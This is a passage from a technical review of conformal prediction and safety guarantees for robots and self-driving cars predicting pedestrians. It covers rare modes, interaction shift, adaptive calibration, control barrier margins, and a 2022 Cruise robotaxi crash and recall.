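An ellipse of one standard deviation should therefore contain 39% of people, and an ellipse of two should contain 86%. When Social LSTM, a well-known network, was trained in the usual way on ETH, a small set of pedestrian recordings, its two-standard-deviation ellipses contained only about 67%.

Their training method penalises the network for any gap between the observed distribution of $d^2$ and this formula, and for the distance between the predicted point and the real position. In tests of four networks on four sets of recordings, the average calibration error fell in 15 of the 16 combinations.

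The benefit to a robot was less consistent. The researchers placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians and gave its planner each network's forecasts. With the new training, the robot reached its goal more often in 10 of the 16 combinations and less often in five, but it still collided with someone in 7% to 21% of runs. Each set had 44 to 108 scenarios, so some of the differences in reaching the goal come from one or two runs. The planner's collision threshold was 20%, so the experiment doesn't test whether calibrated ellipses can support a guarantee of low collision risk.

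Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that conformal prediction uses up recordings, which are scarce in small datasets, and that adjusting the regions afterwards doesn't improve the forecast itself. Both points are fair, but their method has no guarantee for new people. One network had an average calibration error of 0.056 on scenes like those in its training data and 0.152 on unseen scenes. An engineer with enough data could combine the two methods by training the network with theirs and then applying the ranking rule to $d$.

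A single normal distribution also has the wrong shape for two modes. In the pillar example, it would have a standard deviation of about 3 m and peak between the two groups, where nobody goes. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues suggest extending their method to mixtures of several normal distributions, which could have a peak on each side.

### The 4% who step into the road

Suppose 4% of the people at a kerb step into the road, and a small prediction region covers only those who wait. The region satisfies the 95% bound, but over 1,000 encounters it misses all 40 people who step in front of the car.

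Making the region as small as possible encourages this. Tumu and colleagues keep the densest cells first and stop when they reach the target coverage, so they drop a rare mode first. Their vehicle test couldn't reveal the problem because each of its three manoeuvres had a probability of one third, far more than the 10% that the region could leave out.

A stricter bound eventually forces the rare mode into the region. Let $\pi$ be the share of people in some mode and $\varepsilon$ the overall failure rate. The failures within the mode can't exceed all the failures, so

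$$\pi \cdot P(\text{miss} \mid \text{mode}) \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad P(\text{miss} \mid \text{mode}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\pi}.$$

With $\varepsilon=5\%$ and $\pi=4\%$, the limit is 125%, which rules out nothing. To be sure of covering 95% of the people who step out, the engineer needs an overall failure rate of 0.2%, which takes at least 499 recordings. The region must then also cover nearly every odd thing that people do on the pavement, although most of them don't matter for the car's safety.

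Choosing which people to leave out by how much harm a miss could do would make more sense. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) design prediction sets for a decision-maker who wants to avoid very bad outcomes. They report higher utility than existing methods while avoiding critical errors. They haven't tested this on robots, but the idea suits predicting pedestrians at the kerb. If a region must leave out a few people, it should leave out someone who walks towards the shops before it leaves out someone who steps in front of the car.

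### What no method can promise

Ideally, an engineer could guarantee 95% coverage for *this* pedestrian, given her exact position, speed, heading and everything else the car can measure. Vladimir Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman's *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression* (2014) showed that this is impossible without assumptions about how people behave. Barber, Candès and colleagues start from this result in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) and look for weaker guarantees that are still useful.

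The reason is that measurements such as position and speed vary continuously, so the calibration set almost certainly contains nobody in exactly her situation. Suppose a method did give the promise, and that people in a second town behave identically except in a tiny range of situations around hers, where they might go anywhere. A calibration set from either town would almost certainly look the same, so the method would return the same region for her. For the promise to hold in the second town, that region would have to include almost everywhere. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) summarises the result: any such method must produce a trivial prediction set.

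A Boltzmann model avoids the problem by assuming a formula that links her exact situation to all the others, which lets it give a probability for that situation. If the formula is wrong, the probability will be wrong too. Near-copies of the same path can be enough to distort the probability.

Even a prediction region that reaches its stated coverage in every situation can miss a rare mode. Suppose the car can't see any difference between the 4% who will step out and the 96% who will wait. To the car they are all in the same situation, so a region with 95% coverage there may still leave out everyone who steps out. The engineer needs coverage that holds for each action the person might take, but the car learns which action that is only afterwards.

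### Coverage by group and by mode

The engineer can give two weaker guarantees. For coverage by group, she sorts the calibration recordings by something the car can observe in advance, such as the type of crossing or whether the pedestrian is a child, and applies the ranking rule to each group separately. For coverage by mode, she sorts the recordings by what the person went on to do.

| Promise | Smallest calibration set for 95% | Can it leave out all of the 4% who step out? |
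|---|---|---|
| Over all encounters | 19 recordings | Yes |
| In each group | 19 from each group | Yes, in any group where they make up less than 5% |
| In each mode | 19 of each mode, so about 475 in total | No |
| In every exact situation | Impossible without assumptions | Yes, if the car can't tell them apart |

Coverage by mode works even though the car doesn't know in advance which mode the person will choose, because the car checks every mode. Suppose a network estimates each pedestrian's probability of stepping out, and the engineer has recordings of 99 people who did. She ranks the network's estimates for them and takes the fifth lowest, say 2%. The car then treats stepping out as possible for anyone whose estimate is at least 2%. By the usual ranking argument, this rule includes at least 95% of future pedestrians who step out, however poor the network is.

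A poor network makes the car slower instead. If 30% of the people who wait also have an estimate of at least 2%, the car has to treat about a third of all pedestrians as people who might step out. A network that better separates those who wait from those who step out would reduce that share without weakening the guarantee.

This approach needs about as much data as the stricter overall bound, because both require enough recordings of people stepping out. If people step out in 4% of encounters, collecting 99 such recordings takes about 2,500 encounters. The engineer also has to list the modes in advance and label the recordings correctly. Someone who runs back for a dropped glove fits none of the listed modes, so the guarantee doesn't cover her.

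*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* proposes another compromise, which limits a norm of the miss rate across situations. This penalises failures concentrated in a few situations. Suppose the region misses everyone in 4% of situations and nobody in the rest. The average miss rate is 4%, which is within a 5% limit, but the norm with $k=2$ is $\sqrt{0.04\times1^2}=20\%$, which exceeds it. This helps with the people at the kerb only if the car can detect something that distinguishes them.

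### Asking which way the person wants to go

When a robot can't tell which of several things a person will do, it can sometimes ask them. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for calibrating when the robot should ask. A predictor gives a confidence score to each intention on a fixed list, such as which of five hallways the person will use. The robot keeps every intention with a score above a threshold $\lambda$ and works out its best action for each.

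If all the remaining intentions call for the same action, the robot carries it out. For example, it doesn't need to find out whether someone wants soup or crackers if both are in the kitchen. If the intentions call for different actions, the robot asks the person what she wants and acts on the answer. The robot asks fewer questions this way, and it may not need to predict the person's full plan.

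To choose $\lambda$, the researchers run the predictor on 400 calibration scenarios. They also adjust its *temperature*, a number that controls how even the confidence scores are. For each combination of threshold and temperature, they test the hypothesis that the robot will leave out the right action in more than 15% of navigation runs or 25% of sorting runs. They accept a combination only if the calibration results are strong enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. With 99% probability over the choice of calibration scenarios, every accepted combination stays within the limit. The basic ranking rule gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

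When a task has several steps, the method scores the whole run by the lowest confidence given to the right action at any step, just as a whole walk can be scored by its largest error. The failure rate then doesn't have to be divided among the steps.

They compare the robot with KnowNo, an earlier method that uses standard conformal prediction without adjusting the temperature, and with a robot that never asks:

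| Task | Calibrated robot: success | Calibrated robot: runs in which it asks | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: runs in which it asks | Never asks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars share five narrow hallways (simulated) | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Robot follows a person's errands in a house (simulated) | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| Real robot arm sorts objects into three bins | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
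| Two real arms sort one object | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

In the hallways, the calibrated robot does about as well as KnowNo while asking less than half as many questions. With a real arm, the reduction is much smaller. The robot still asks for help in 87% of tasks, probably because its predictor is poor. That predictor is GPT-4V, a general-purpose vision and language model that wasn't trained for the task. With an improved predictor in the hallways, the robot asks in only 4% of runs and still succeeds in 87%.

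Asking questions can't account for all of the calibrated robot's gains. In the house, it beat the robot that never asks by 25 percentage points without asking any questions itself. With the better hallway predictor, it led by 19 points but asked in only 4% of runs, so questions could account for at most 4 points of that lead. Adding together the scores of intentions that call for the same action may explain some of the difference. The house results also changed a lot during the project. In an earlier workshop paper, Lidard and colleagues reported that the robot asked in 34% of the house runs.

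The two navigation tasks used simulated people, who chose their intentions at random. The limits are also loose for anything that could hurt someone. The other car chooses each hallway with a probability of 20%, so a 15% limit would allow the robot to leave out the right action in up to 75% of the runs in which the car chose one particular hallway. Tighter limits take more data. With 400 scenarios, the method can't certify a 1% limit even if the robot makes no mistakes. A 1% limit would take 459 scenarios without a mistake, and a 0.1% limit about 4,600.

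The same procedure can also limit how often the robot asks for help. As the engineer lowers the limits on questions and mistakes, fewer combinations of threshold and temperature satisfy both, until none does. She then needs a better predictor, or must accept more questions or more mistakes.

Lidard and colleagues assume that the person cooperates, has one of the listed intentions and can explain it when asked. The guarantee covers the choice of action but not how well the robot carries it out. In the two-arm task, the robot chose correctly in 75% of cases but completed only 67% of the 30 cases the researchers ran on the real arms.

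### When there is no time to ask

A car moving at 50 km/h covers 14 m every second. If asking a pedestrian a question and hearing the answer took three seconds, the car would travel 42 m, more than the 32 m it needs to stop with comfortable braking of 3 m/s². The pedestrian also couldn't hear the question. Lidard and colleagues point out that vehicles could almost always stay safe if they all declared their intentions all the time, but that this would be burdensome. A person at the kerb has no equivalent of a car's indicators.

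The car can also wait to see what she does instead of asking. In *contingency planning*, the car prepares a separate plan for each mode, all of which start the same way. The shared part has to be safe whatever she does. For example, a car that is 60 m from the crossing can drive on for 28 m, or about two seconds, and still stop comfortably if she steps out. A planner that must use a single plan for every mode has to plan from the beginning to stop.

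Slowing down early gives the car longer to decide. At 30 km/h it can stop comfortably in 12 m, so it can watch her until it is much closer to the crossing. The car can use a calibrated set of modes to decide when to slow down, just as Lidard and colleagues' robot uses one to decide when to ask. A false alarm delays the car by a few seconds, whereas it makes the robot ask an unnecessary question. The car checks the set many times as it approaches, so the calibration has to cover the whole approach, for example by using the lowest score at any moment.

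The set matters most when the pedestrian gives no warning. Suppose she steps out when the car is 10 m away. Even if it brakes hard, at 8 m/s² with no delay, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 12 m to stop and hits her. A car that has already slowed to 30 km/h needs just over 4 m. The car would have slowed only if its prediction had included the 4% of people who step out.

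## People who change course because of the robot

A car that slows near a crossing can change what the pedestrian does. Someone who would have waited for a car at 50 km/h may take the slowing as an invitation and step out. If an engineer calibrated the car's predictions on recordings of encounters at 50 km/h, the calibration reflects how people behave around a faster car.

This is an *interaction shift*, and any robot that acts on its prediction regions risks causing one. Let $D(q)$ be the distribution of encounters when the robot stays outside circles of radius $q$, and let $R$ be the forecast error. If the engineer records encounters with a robot that uses no circles, the ranking rule gives her a radius for which

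$$P_{D(0)}(R \le q) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Once the robot uses that radius, the promise it needs is

$$P_{D(q)}(R \le q) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

More recordings of the same kind don't help, because they also come from $D(0)$. Lindemann and colleagues' safety theorem avoids the problem by assuming the two distributions are the same. The network in the merging experiment had a similar gap in its data, which contained few drivers who reacted strongly to the robot.

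Coverage can go up or down. A robot that swings wide may let people keep walking straight, which makes them easier to predict. It may also cut across someone else's path and make them swerve.

### Calibrating, deploying and calibrating again

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, look for a radius that is still valid after the others have reacted to it. They build on *performative prediction*, the study of forecasts that change the outcomes they forecast. Their method repeats the calibration, each time with the robot that the previous round produced:

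1. The robot drives with its current radii, one for each number of steps ahead, while the engineers record a fresh set of encounters. The radii start at zero.
2. For each encounter and each number of steps ahead, the engineers take the largest forecast error at any moment.
3. The ranking rule turns these errors into new radii $\hat q_{r+1}$.
4. The robot moves most of the way to the new radii, $q_{r+1} = (1-\gamma)\,q_r + \gamma\,\hat q_{r+1}$, with $\gamma$ at 0.8 or 0.9 in the main tests.
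5. The engineers stop when the radii change by less than a set amount.

The convergence theorem depends on two constants. To define them, Binny and Dixit use the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, which is the smallest average distance by which the trajectories in one distribution would have to move to turn it into another. If $CP(D)$ is the radius that the ranking rule gives for a distribution $D$, the constants satisfy

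$$|CP(D_1)-CP(D_2)| \le L_{CP}\,W_1(D_1,D_2), \qquad W_1\big(D(q_1),D(q_2)\big) \le L_{MPC}\,|q_1-q_2|.$$

The radius changes by at most $L_{CP}$ times the change in behaviour, and behaviour changes by at most $L_{MPC}$ times the change in radius. One round of the loop therefore multiplies the distance between two behaviour distributions by at most $L_{MPC}\,L_{CP}$. If this product is below 1, the loop converges to the same distribution and radius $q^*$ wherever it starts. The calibration data then follow the same distribution as behaviour around the deployed robot, so the coverage guarantee holds in use.

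Suppose that the prediction errors require a radius of 40 cm when the robot uses no circles, and that each extra 10 cm of radius unsettles people enough to add 5 cm to the next calibrated radius. Without the smoothing in step 4, the radii run 40, 60, 70 and 75 cm and approach 80 cm. A robot calibrated only once would use 40 cm, although it would need 60 cm for the encounters that radius causes. If each extra 10 cm added 12 cm instead, the radii would run 40, 88 and 146 cm and keep growing without ever reaching the radius needed.

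Smoothing helps when the loop overshoots, which happens if a wider radius makes people easier to predict and the next radius comes out too small. It can't stop a runaway loop, because every round still pushes the radius upwards.

### When someone switches sides

Binny and Dixit assume that both constants exist and that their product is small enough, but they don't measure either one. They justify $L_{MPC}$ for a planner with a strongly convex cost and constraints that vary smoothly, "without abrupt switching". A constraint to stay outside a circle doesn't fit that description well. The planner has two separate good paths, one on each side of the person, because the path halfway between them runs through the person. A slightly larger radius can make the planner jump from one path to the other.

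People can also change course abruptly. Suppose the robot expects a woman to keep left. If its radius is below 80 cm, it comes close enough that she crosses to the right, and the forecast is wrong by a metre. If the radius is larger, she keeps left and the forecast is wrong by only 30 cm. Calibration therefore turns a radius of 30 cm into one of a metre, then back into 30 cm. No radius stays the same after recalibration, so the loop never settles. Smoothing makes the swings smaller but doesn't end them.

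A crowd's behaviour changes less abruptly than one person's, because people switch sides at different radii. Suppose the share who cross to the right falls gradually from 20% at a radius of 30 cm to 1% at a metre. Behaviour then changes smoothly with the radius, but the 95% radius still jumps from 30 cm to a metre when the share who cross passes 5%.

The ranking rule can break the theorem's condition even when people's average behaviour satisfies it. Binny and Dixit argue that $L_{CP}$ is at most 1 under mild assumptions. That holds if everyone's error changes by the same small amount, but not if a few people's errors change a lot. Suppose 95.1% of errors in a crowd are 0.5 m and 4.9% are 4 m. If another 0.2% of people switch to the large error, the average change is 7 mm but the 95% radius grows by 3.5 m, so $L_{CP}$ would have to be at least 500.

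The engineer can still use a radius if the loop doesn't converge, as long as that radius contains people often enough *while the robot is using it*. Several radii may meet this condition. In the example, a radius of one metre is safe because hardly anyone crosses, and those who do stay within it. The loop moves away from one metre only because a smaller radius would have fitted the same recordings. An engineer who cares more about safety than about saving space could keep the one-metre radius, after checking its coverage on new encounters.

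### Two and three vehicles in simulation

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that start around a circle and head for goals on roughly the opposite side. In the two-vehicle tests, only the robot used calibrated radii. In the three-vehicle tests, all the vehicles did, so each vehicle's new radii also changed the data for the other two. The table gives results from 200 test runs. A "miss" is a forecast whose region doesn't contain the other vehicle.

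| Method | Two vehicles: collisions | Misses (15% allowed) | Success | Three vehicles: collisions | Misses (10% allowed) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radius | 43.0% | – | 57.0% | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained each round | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

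The single-calibration row is good evidence that interaction shift matters. Its radii were far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three, so an engineer couldn't have corrected them by always adding or always subtracting a margin. The large radii with two vehicles were safe but sometimes left both waiting for each other.

The abstract claims up to 9.6% better success than other methods based on conformal prediction. This appears to be the ratio of 97.0% to 88.5% in the three-vehicle test, a gain of 8.5 percentage points, or 17 runs in 200. The 97.0% is for the version that retrains the predictor as well as recalibrating. Recalibration alone cut misses from 40.4% to 11.0%, still slightly above the limit, and had a slightly lower success rate than a single calibration.

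The three-vehicle test also shows the limits of the theorem. Recalibration met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the radii had settled only temporarily. When Binny and Dixit let recalibration continue, the radii began to swing again, most strongly when there was little smoothing. They conclude that the fixed point is unstable. A loop that met the theorem's conditions would have kept converging, so this one probably didn't meet them.

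Model predictive control, rather than a person, drove each of the other simulated vehicles. Every tenth of a second, it replanned an efficient path to the vehicle's goal that kept clear of the others' predicted positions. Such a planner always takes the robot into account, whereas a person may not see it at all. If the robot leaves slightly more room, the planner's path usually changes only slightly. These simulated drivers are therefore a favourable case for a theorem that requires smooth responses.

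Repeating the loop among real people would also be difficult in practice. The method starts with no radius, and in simulation a robot with no radius collided in more than a third of runs. An engineer would have to start with a very wide radius and reduce it from there. Each round would also require a new batch of encounters, which numbered 250 in these tests.

### Changing the radius after every miss

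*Adaptive conformal prediction* updates the regions after each observation, with no separate rounds. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced it in 2021, and Dixit and other colleagues applied it to robot planning in 2023. If $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, the robot uses an adjustable level $\alpha_t$ to pick its radius from recent errors, and then sets

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

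where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 if she was inside. The step size $\gamma$ here has nothing to do with the smoothing above. With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\gamma=0.01$, a miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next region larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so one miss takes 19 successes to undo.

Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

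$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The level can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the region becomes infinite and the misses stop, and above 1 the region becomes empty and every step is a miss. The average miss rate is therefore within about $1/(\gamma T)$ of the target. This bound doesn't depend on how people behave, so it holds even if they react to the robot, which is an advantage over a fixed calibration.

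But the guarantee covers only the average miss rate. With $\gamma=0.01$ and four steps a second, it puts that rate within 10 percentage points of the target after about four minutes and within one point after about 40. It doesn't limit the misses in a single ten-second crossing. A robot that used an infinite region for 19 steps and an empty one for the twentieth would still satisfy the guarantee.

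The misses may also come at the worst time. While people walk past without incident, the regions shrink. When the robot then meets a group that behaves differently, it starts with small regions and needs several misses to enlarge them. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, measured this in a simulated crowd in which fast walkers cut across the robot's route. The target was 90% coverage, and the table gives the results for forecasts one step ahead:

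| Time into the run | Coverage of adaptive circles | Area | Coverage of adaptive ellipses | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 88.0% | 0.10 m² | 88.4% | 0.09 m² |
| Step 40 | 52.3% | 1.07 m² | 74.0% | 0.56 m² |
| Step 80 | 91.4% | 2.06 m² | 89.7% | 0.45 m² |

At step 40 the circles missed almost half of the people, although they were ten times as large as at step 10. By step 80 coverage had recovered. The ellipses, which stretch in the directions where recent errors have been largest, did better with about half the area but still missed a quarter of the people. Li and colleagues also cap the size of the regions to keep the robot moving, so even the long-run guarantee no longer strictly applies.

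Their robot uses a learned driving policy with a penalty for entering the regions. It collided in 2.2% of runs in crowds like those it had trained on, and in 13% to 24% of runs in three kinds of unfamiliar crowd. The robot didn't cause these differences between crowds, so the test measures how quickly adaptation works, not how well it copes when people change their behavior because of the robot.

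The system it improves on comes from *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). That system runs several estimates of the radius at once, each with its own step size, and favours whichever has been doing well. When a fifth of the simulated people could move at twice the usual top speed, the robot collided in 12.8% of runs. A version that was given the same regions but not penalised for entering them collided in 23.0%, so most of the benefit came from the penalty. Another shift, to a different model of how the simulated people walk, reduced collisions from 2.9% to 1.0%.

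A robot can also fail in the opposite way, by stopping. Suppose it picks its radius from the last 30 errors, again with $\alpha=5\%$ and $\gamma=0.01$. Two misses in a row lower the level to 3.1%. At that level the ranking rule needs at least 32 errors to give a finite radius, so with 30 the radius is infinite. *CoCoNav* reports that adaptive regions repeatedly became infinite after a shift, and that a planner that had to avoid them reached its goal in only 20% of trials in one simulated crowd. *CoCoNav*'s own planner treats the regions as a soft penalty, then checks the finished plan against them and looks for a safer manoeuvre if the check fails. In the same crowd, it always reached its goal but came too close to someone in 20% of trials, compared with 10% for the planner that had to avoid the regions.

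*CoCoNav* also bounds the long-run share of time that the robot is too close to someone. The bound is the target miss rate, plus the share of time with no certified plan or an undetected pedestrian, plus a term proportional to $1/\log T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that last term.

Jordan Lekeufack and colleagues proposed *conformal decision theory*, which applies the same kind of feedback to the robot's decisions. It adjusts how cautious the robot is according to its past losses, and doesn't need a prediction region. This is useful because many forecast errors do no harm. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* that a controller built on this theory limits only the average violation over time, whereas a robot among people needs a limit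 at each step.

### Simulating the response to each plan

If a robot can predict how people will respond to its plan, it doesn't have to learn from mistakes made around real people. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) puts a simulator inside the planner. The robot first makes a plan as if its forecasts were exact. It then simulates the crowd's response to that plan several times, measures the forecaster's errors on the simulated walks, and replans with radii based on those errors. It can repeat this process before it moves, and Huang and colleagues report that the method runs in real time with suitable settings.

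This replaces the recordings with a model of how people behave. The simulator is ORCA, the crowd model that Lindemann and colleagues also used. Each walker has a goal, knows where everyone nearby is, and chooses a velocity that avoids collisions on the assumption that the others are doing the same. Huang and colleagues vary the walkers' goals at random, but every walker still cooperates. A real pedestrian looking at her phone won't make room for the robot as a simulated walker would. The radius may then be too small, and the calibration can't reveal this because it uses only simulated errors. The guarantee now depends on the simulator's model of behaviour, much as it would depend on a rationality model.

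The theorem also assumes that the plan and the simulated response have stopped changing each other, and that the planner has a solution. With $N$ people and $H$ future steps, it then gives

$$P(\text{no collision over the } H \text{ steps}) \ge 1-\alpha N H.$$

The main test had ten people, five steps and an $\alpha$ of 5%. The bound is then $1-2.5$, which is below zero and so gives no guarantee. A 95% bound would need an $\alpha$ of 0.1%. That requires collecting about a thousand prediction errors, which is easy in simulation, but the radii would be larger and the planner would fail to find a solution more often. When it fails, the robot follows its last workable plan, and the guarantee lapses if this lasts longer than the forecast.

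Huang and colleagues ran 100 simulated cases for each setting. A fixed radius calibrated on crowds without a robot contained people throughout the forecast 85% of the time. Adaptive conformal prediction achieved 89% to 91%, and the new method 93%. The theory guarantees 75% for $\alpha=5\%$ over five steps, so the shift reduced coverage here but not below the guarantee. Better coverage didn't lead to fewer collisions, since the fixed radius succeeded in 99 cases and the new method in 96 to 99, depending on its settings.

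ORCA also controlled the people in the test, so the robot's model of them was nearly right. Huang and colleagues think this is why one round of simulation worked as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more. More rounds would make the plan agree better with the simulator, but wouldn't correct the simulator's errors about people. A fairer test would calibrate with ORCA and then use walkers who follow another model, as Yao and colleagues did when they changed the crowd.

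### Calibrating the safety margin

Gonzales and colleagues calibrate a safety margin directly, which means that forecast errors matter only to the extent that they affect safety. Let $d$ be the distance between robot and person, and let $h = d^2 - 1$, which is negative when they are less than a metre apart. Leaving out a small correction for the time between updates, their controller requires

$$B = \frac{dh}{dt} + h \ge 0.$$

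This is a *control barrier function* condition. It lets the robot approach quickly from far away and makes it slow down as it gets close. If the person stands still, the robot may approach at up to 1.33 m/s when it is 3 m away, but at only 0.42 m/s when it is 1.5 m away.

The true $B$ depends on how the person moves, so the robot has only a forecast $\hat B$. It therefore requires $\hat B \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the margin. Gonzales and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by *conformal risk control*, which limits the average size of a loss where ordinary conformal prediction limits the probability of a miss. Their loss is the amount by which the forecast error exceeds the margin:

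$$\mathcal L(\lambda) = \max\big(0,\; |B-\hat B|-\lambda\big).$$

The method uses the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps a weighted average of this loss, corrected for the finite sample, below $\alpha$ on simulated encounters. A small network then learns to predict the right margin from the current situation.

By Markov's inequality, if the average loss is at most $\alpha+\beta$, the chance that the loss exceeds $(\alpha+\beta)/p$ is at most $p$. The robot must add $(\alpha+\beta)/p$ to the margin to be safe at the next step with probability $1-p$. The term $\beta$ measures how far the data are from being exchangeable. Gonzales and colleagues say that it is hard to compute but probably small if conditions change gradually. They assume that the robot is safe at the start of the step, that the forecast error has some upper limit, and that everyone's motion is smooth.

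The extra margin can slow the robot considerably. With $\alpha=1\%$, a 99% guarantee and $\beta=0$, the margin equals 1. At 1.5 m from a standing person, that alone would cut the permitted approach speed from 0.42 to 0.08 m/s. The robot's published algorithm uses only the predicted $\lambda$, without the extra margin, so the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm as written. The guarantee also applies to only one step of a tenth of a second. Over an eight-second encounter, a 1% risk at each step could add up to 80%.

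They tested it in five crowd scenarios, with 100 trials of each, and in 100 head-on encounters in which the simulated person passed on the left or right at random:

| Controller | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores forecast uncertainty | 38.8% | 96.4% | 16% | 100% |
| Fixed calibrated margin | 10.2% | 31.6% | 0% | 14% |
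| Margin adapted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% | 2% | 78% |

The adapted margin is clearly the best compromise, but the robot still violated its safety constraint at a rate of 53% in the crowds and 15% in the head-on encounters. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed the 99% target and attribute this to the network's imperfect estimates of the margin.

The researchers generated the people in the crowds with a diffusion model, a network that produces random but realistic examples. They had trained it on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present, so at best the simulated people treat the robot as another pedestrian. The researchers also calibrated the margin with a controller that lacked it, then deployed one that had it. Calibrating only once in this way failed in Binny and Dixit's three-vehicle test. The researchers acknowledge that a distribution shift would weaken their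 method and leave the problem to future work.

### Allowing for a shift in advance

*Robust conformal methods* enlarge the region beforehand so that it stays valid for every distribution within some distance of the calibration data. Binny and Dixit draw on a method by Liviu Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), which separates small changes by everyone from arbitrary changes by a few. Suppose the engineer believes the robot will change most people's forecast errors by at most 20 cm, and up to 3% of people may do anything. For 95% coverage, she takes the radius that covers 98% of the calibration errors and adds 20 cm.

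This suits people who switch sides better than the smoothness condition does, because it allows a few of them to change completely. It also needs no further rounds of calibration. But the radius for 95% coverage becomes infinite if 5% or more of people may do anything. The engineer also has to choose the two limits before she has seen anyone react to the final robot. A wider radius may provoke a larger reaction, so she would still have to check that the limits hold once the robot is using that radius.

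### Which tests involved real people

| Study | Who took the part of people in the measured tests | Trials among real people |
|---|---|---|
| Binny and Dixit | Simulated vehicles that plan by optimising | None |
| Huang and colleagues | ORCA walkers | None |
| Gonzales and colleagues | A noisy goal-seeking walker, and walkers from a diffusion model | None |
| Yao and colleagues | ORCA walkers and walkers from a second model | Outdoor runs in sparse and dense crowds |
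| *CoCoNav* | Simulated pedestrians | Runs with a four-legged robot |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated pedestrians | A demonstration on video |

The people in the last three rows could react to the robot, but the main texts of these papers give no collision or coverage rates for them. The runs show that the software works on a real robot with real sensors, but not whether the regions contained people as often as intended once those people had seen the robot.

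The engineer could feasibly test whether the failure rate is at most 5%. As with calibration walks, 59 independent encounters with the robot using its final radius, and no misses, would let her claim 95% coverage with 95% confidence. With one miss, she would need 93 encounters in total. The result would apply to people who know the robot about as well as those she tested. Pedestrians who have learned that it always gives way may start to walk in front of it, so she would have to repeat the test after the robot had been on the same street for a few months.

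## Failed predictions on public roads

Automated taxis encounter far more people than any experiment includes. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). When an automated taxi crashes in the United States, its operator reports the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. If the software has a safety defect, the operator also files a recall report, although the "recall" is usually a software update. These reports often show that a car's software made a wrong prediction, but rarely whether the software had left out what actually happened, given it too low a probability, lost track of the person or planned badly.

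### A left turn in San Francisco

Late on 3 June 2022, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, began a left turn across oncoming traffic. A car was approaching in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) explains that the taxi's software predicted the car would turn right, directly into the taxi's path. An emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to prevent a front-end collision. The other driver then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the taxi's right rear side. The crash injured two people (Hope, *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash*, 2022).

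Cruise argues that the turning lane made a right turn the reasonable forecast, but the car's speed was evidence against a turn. If the corner had a radius of about 10 m, turning at 40 mph would require a sideways acceleration of more than three times gravity. The driver would first have had to slow to roughly 14 mph, which takes about 17 m of hard braking. A turn therefore became less likely as the car approached the corner without slowing.

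Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of drivers in the lane turn right and the rest go straight on. Suppose also that 2% of those who turn are still doing 40 mph this close to the corner, compared with 20% of those who go straight on. For a car doing 40 mph here, Bayes' rule then cuts the probability of a right turn from 95% to 66%. Software that used only the lane would stay at 95%.

Even so, braking may have been the right choice if a right turn was 66% likely. Suppose a front-end collision is three times as bad as a hit on the rear side, and that braking prevents only the first while driving on prevents only the second. Then the taxi should brake whenever a right turn is more than 25% likely. Cruise similarly argues that the software chose the risk less likely to end in a serious collision.

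That account suggests that the software had considered the straight path, so a missing mode probably did not cause the crash. The cause could be a wrong probability, a bad plan, or neither. Even if a forecast of 66% is correct, the driver will still go straight about one time in three after the planner brakes. NHTSA's summary of the defect, which Shepardson (2022) quotes in *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash*, covers both a wrong prediction and too little reaction to the sudden change of path. Cruise entered "not reported" as the cause.

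After the crash, Cruise disabled such left turns and reduced the area where its taxis drove. On 6 July it released new software that improved predictions "in various ways", including in similar conditions, and then gradually brought the turns back. The company concluded that with the new software, the taxi would have taken a different path and avoided the collision, but it doesn't describe the path or the new forecast. The recall of 80 vehicles came seven weeks after the update. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), NHTSA had suggested the recall as the proper way to inform the public.

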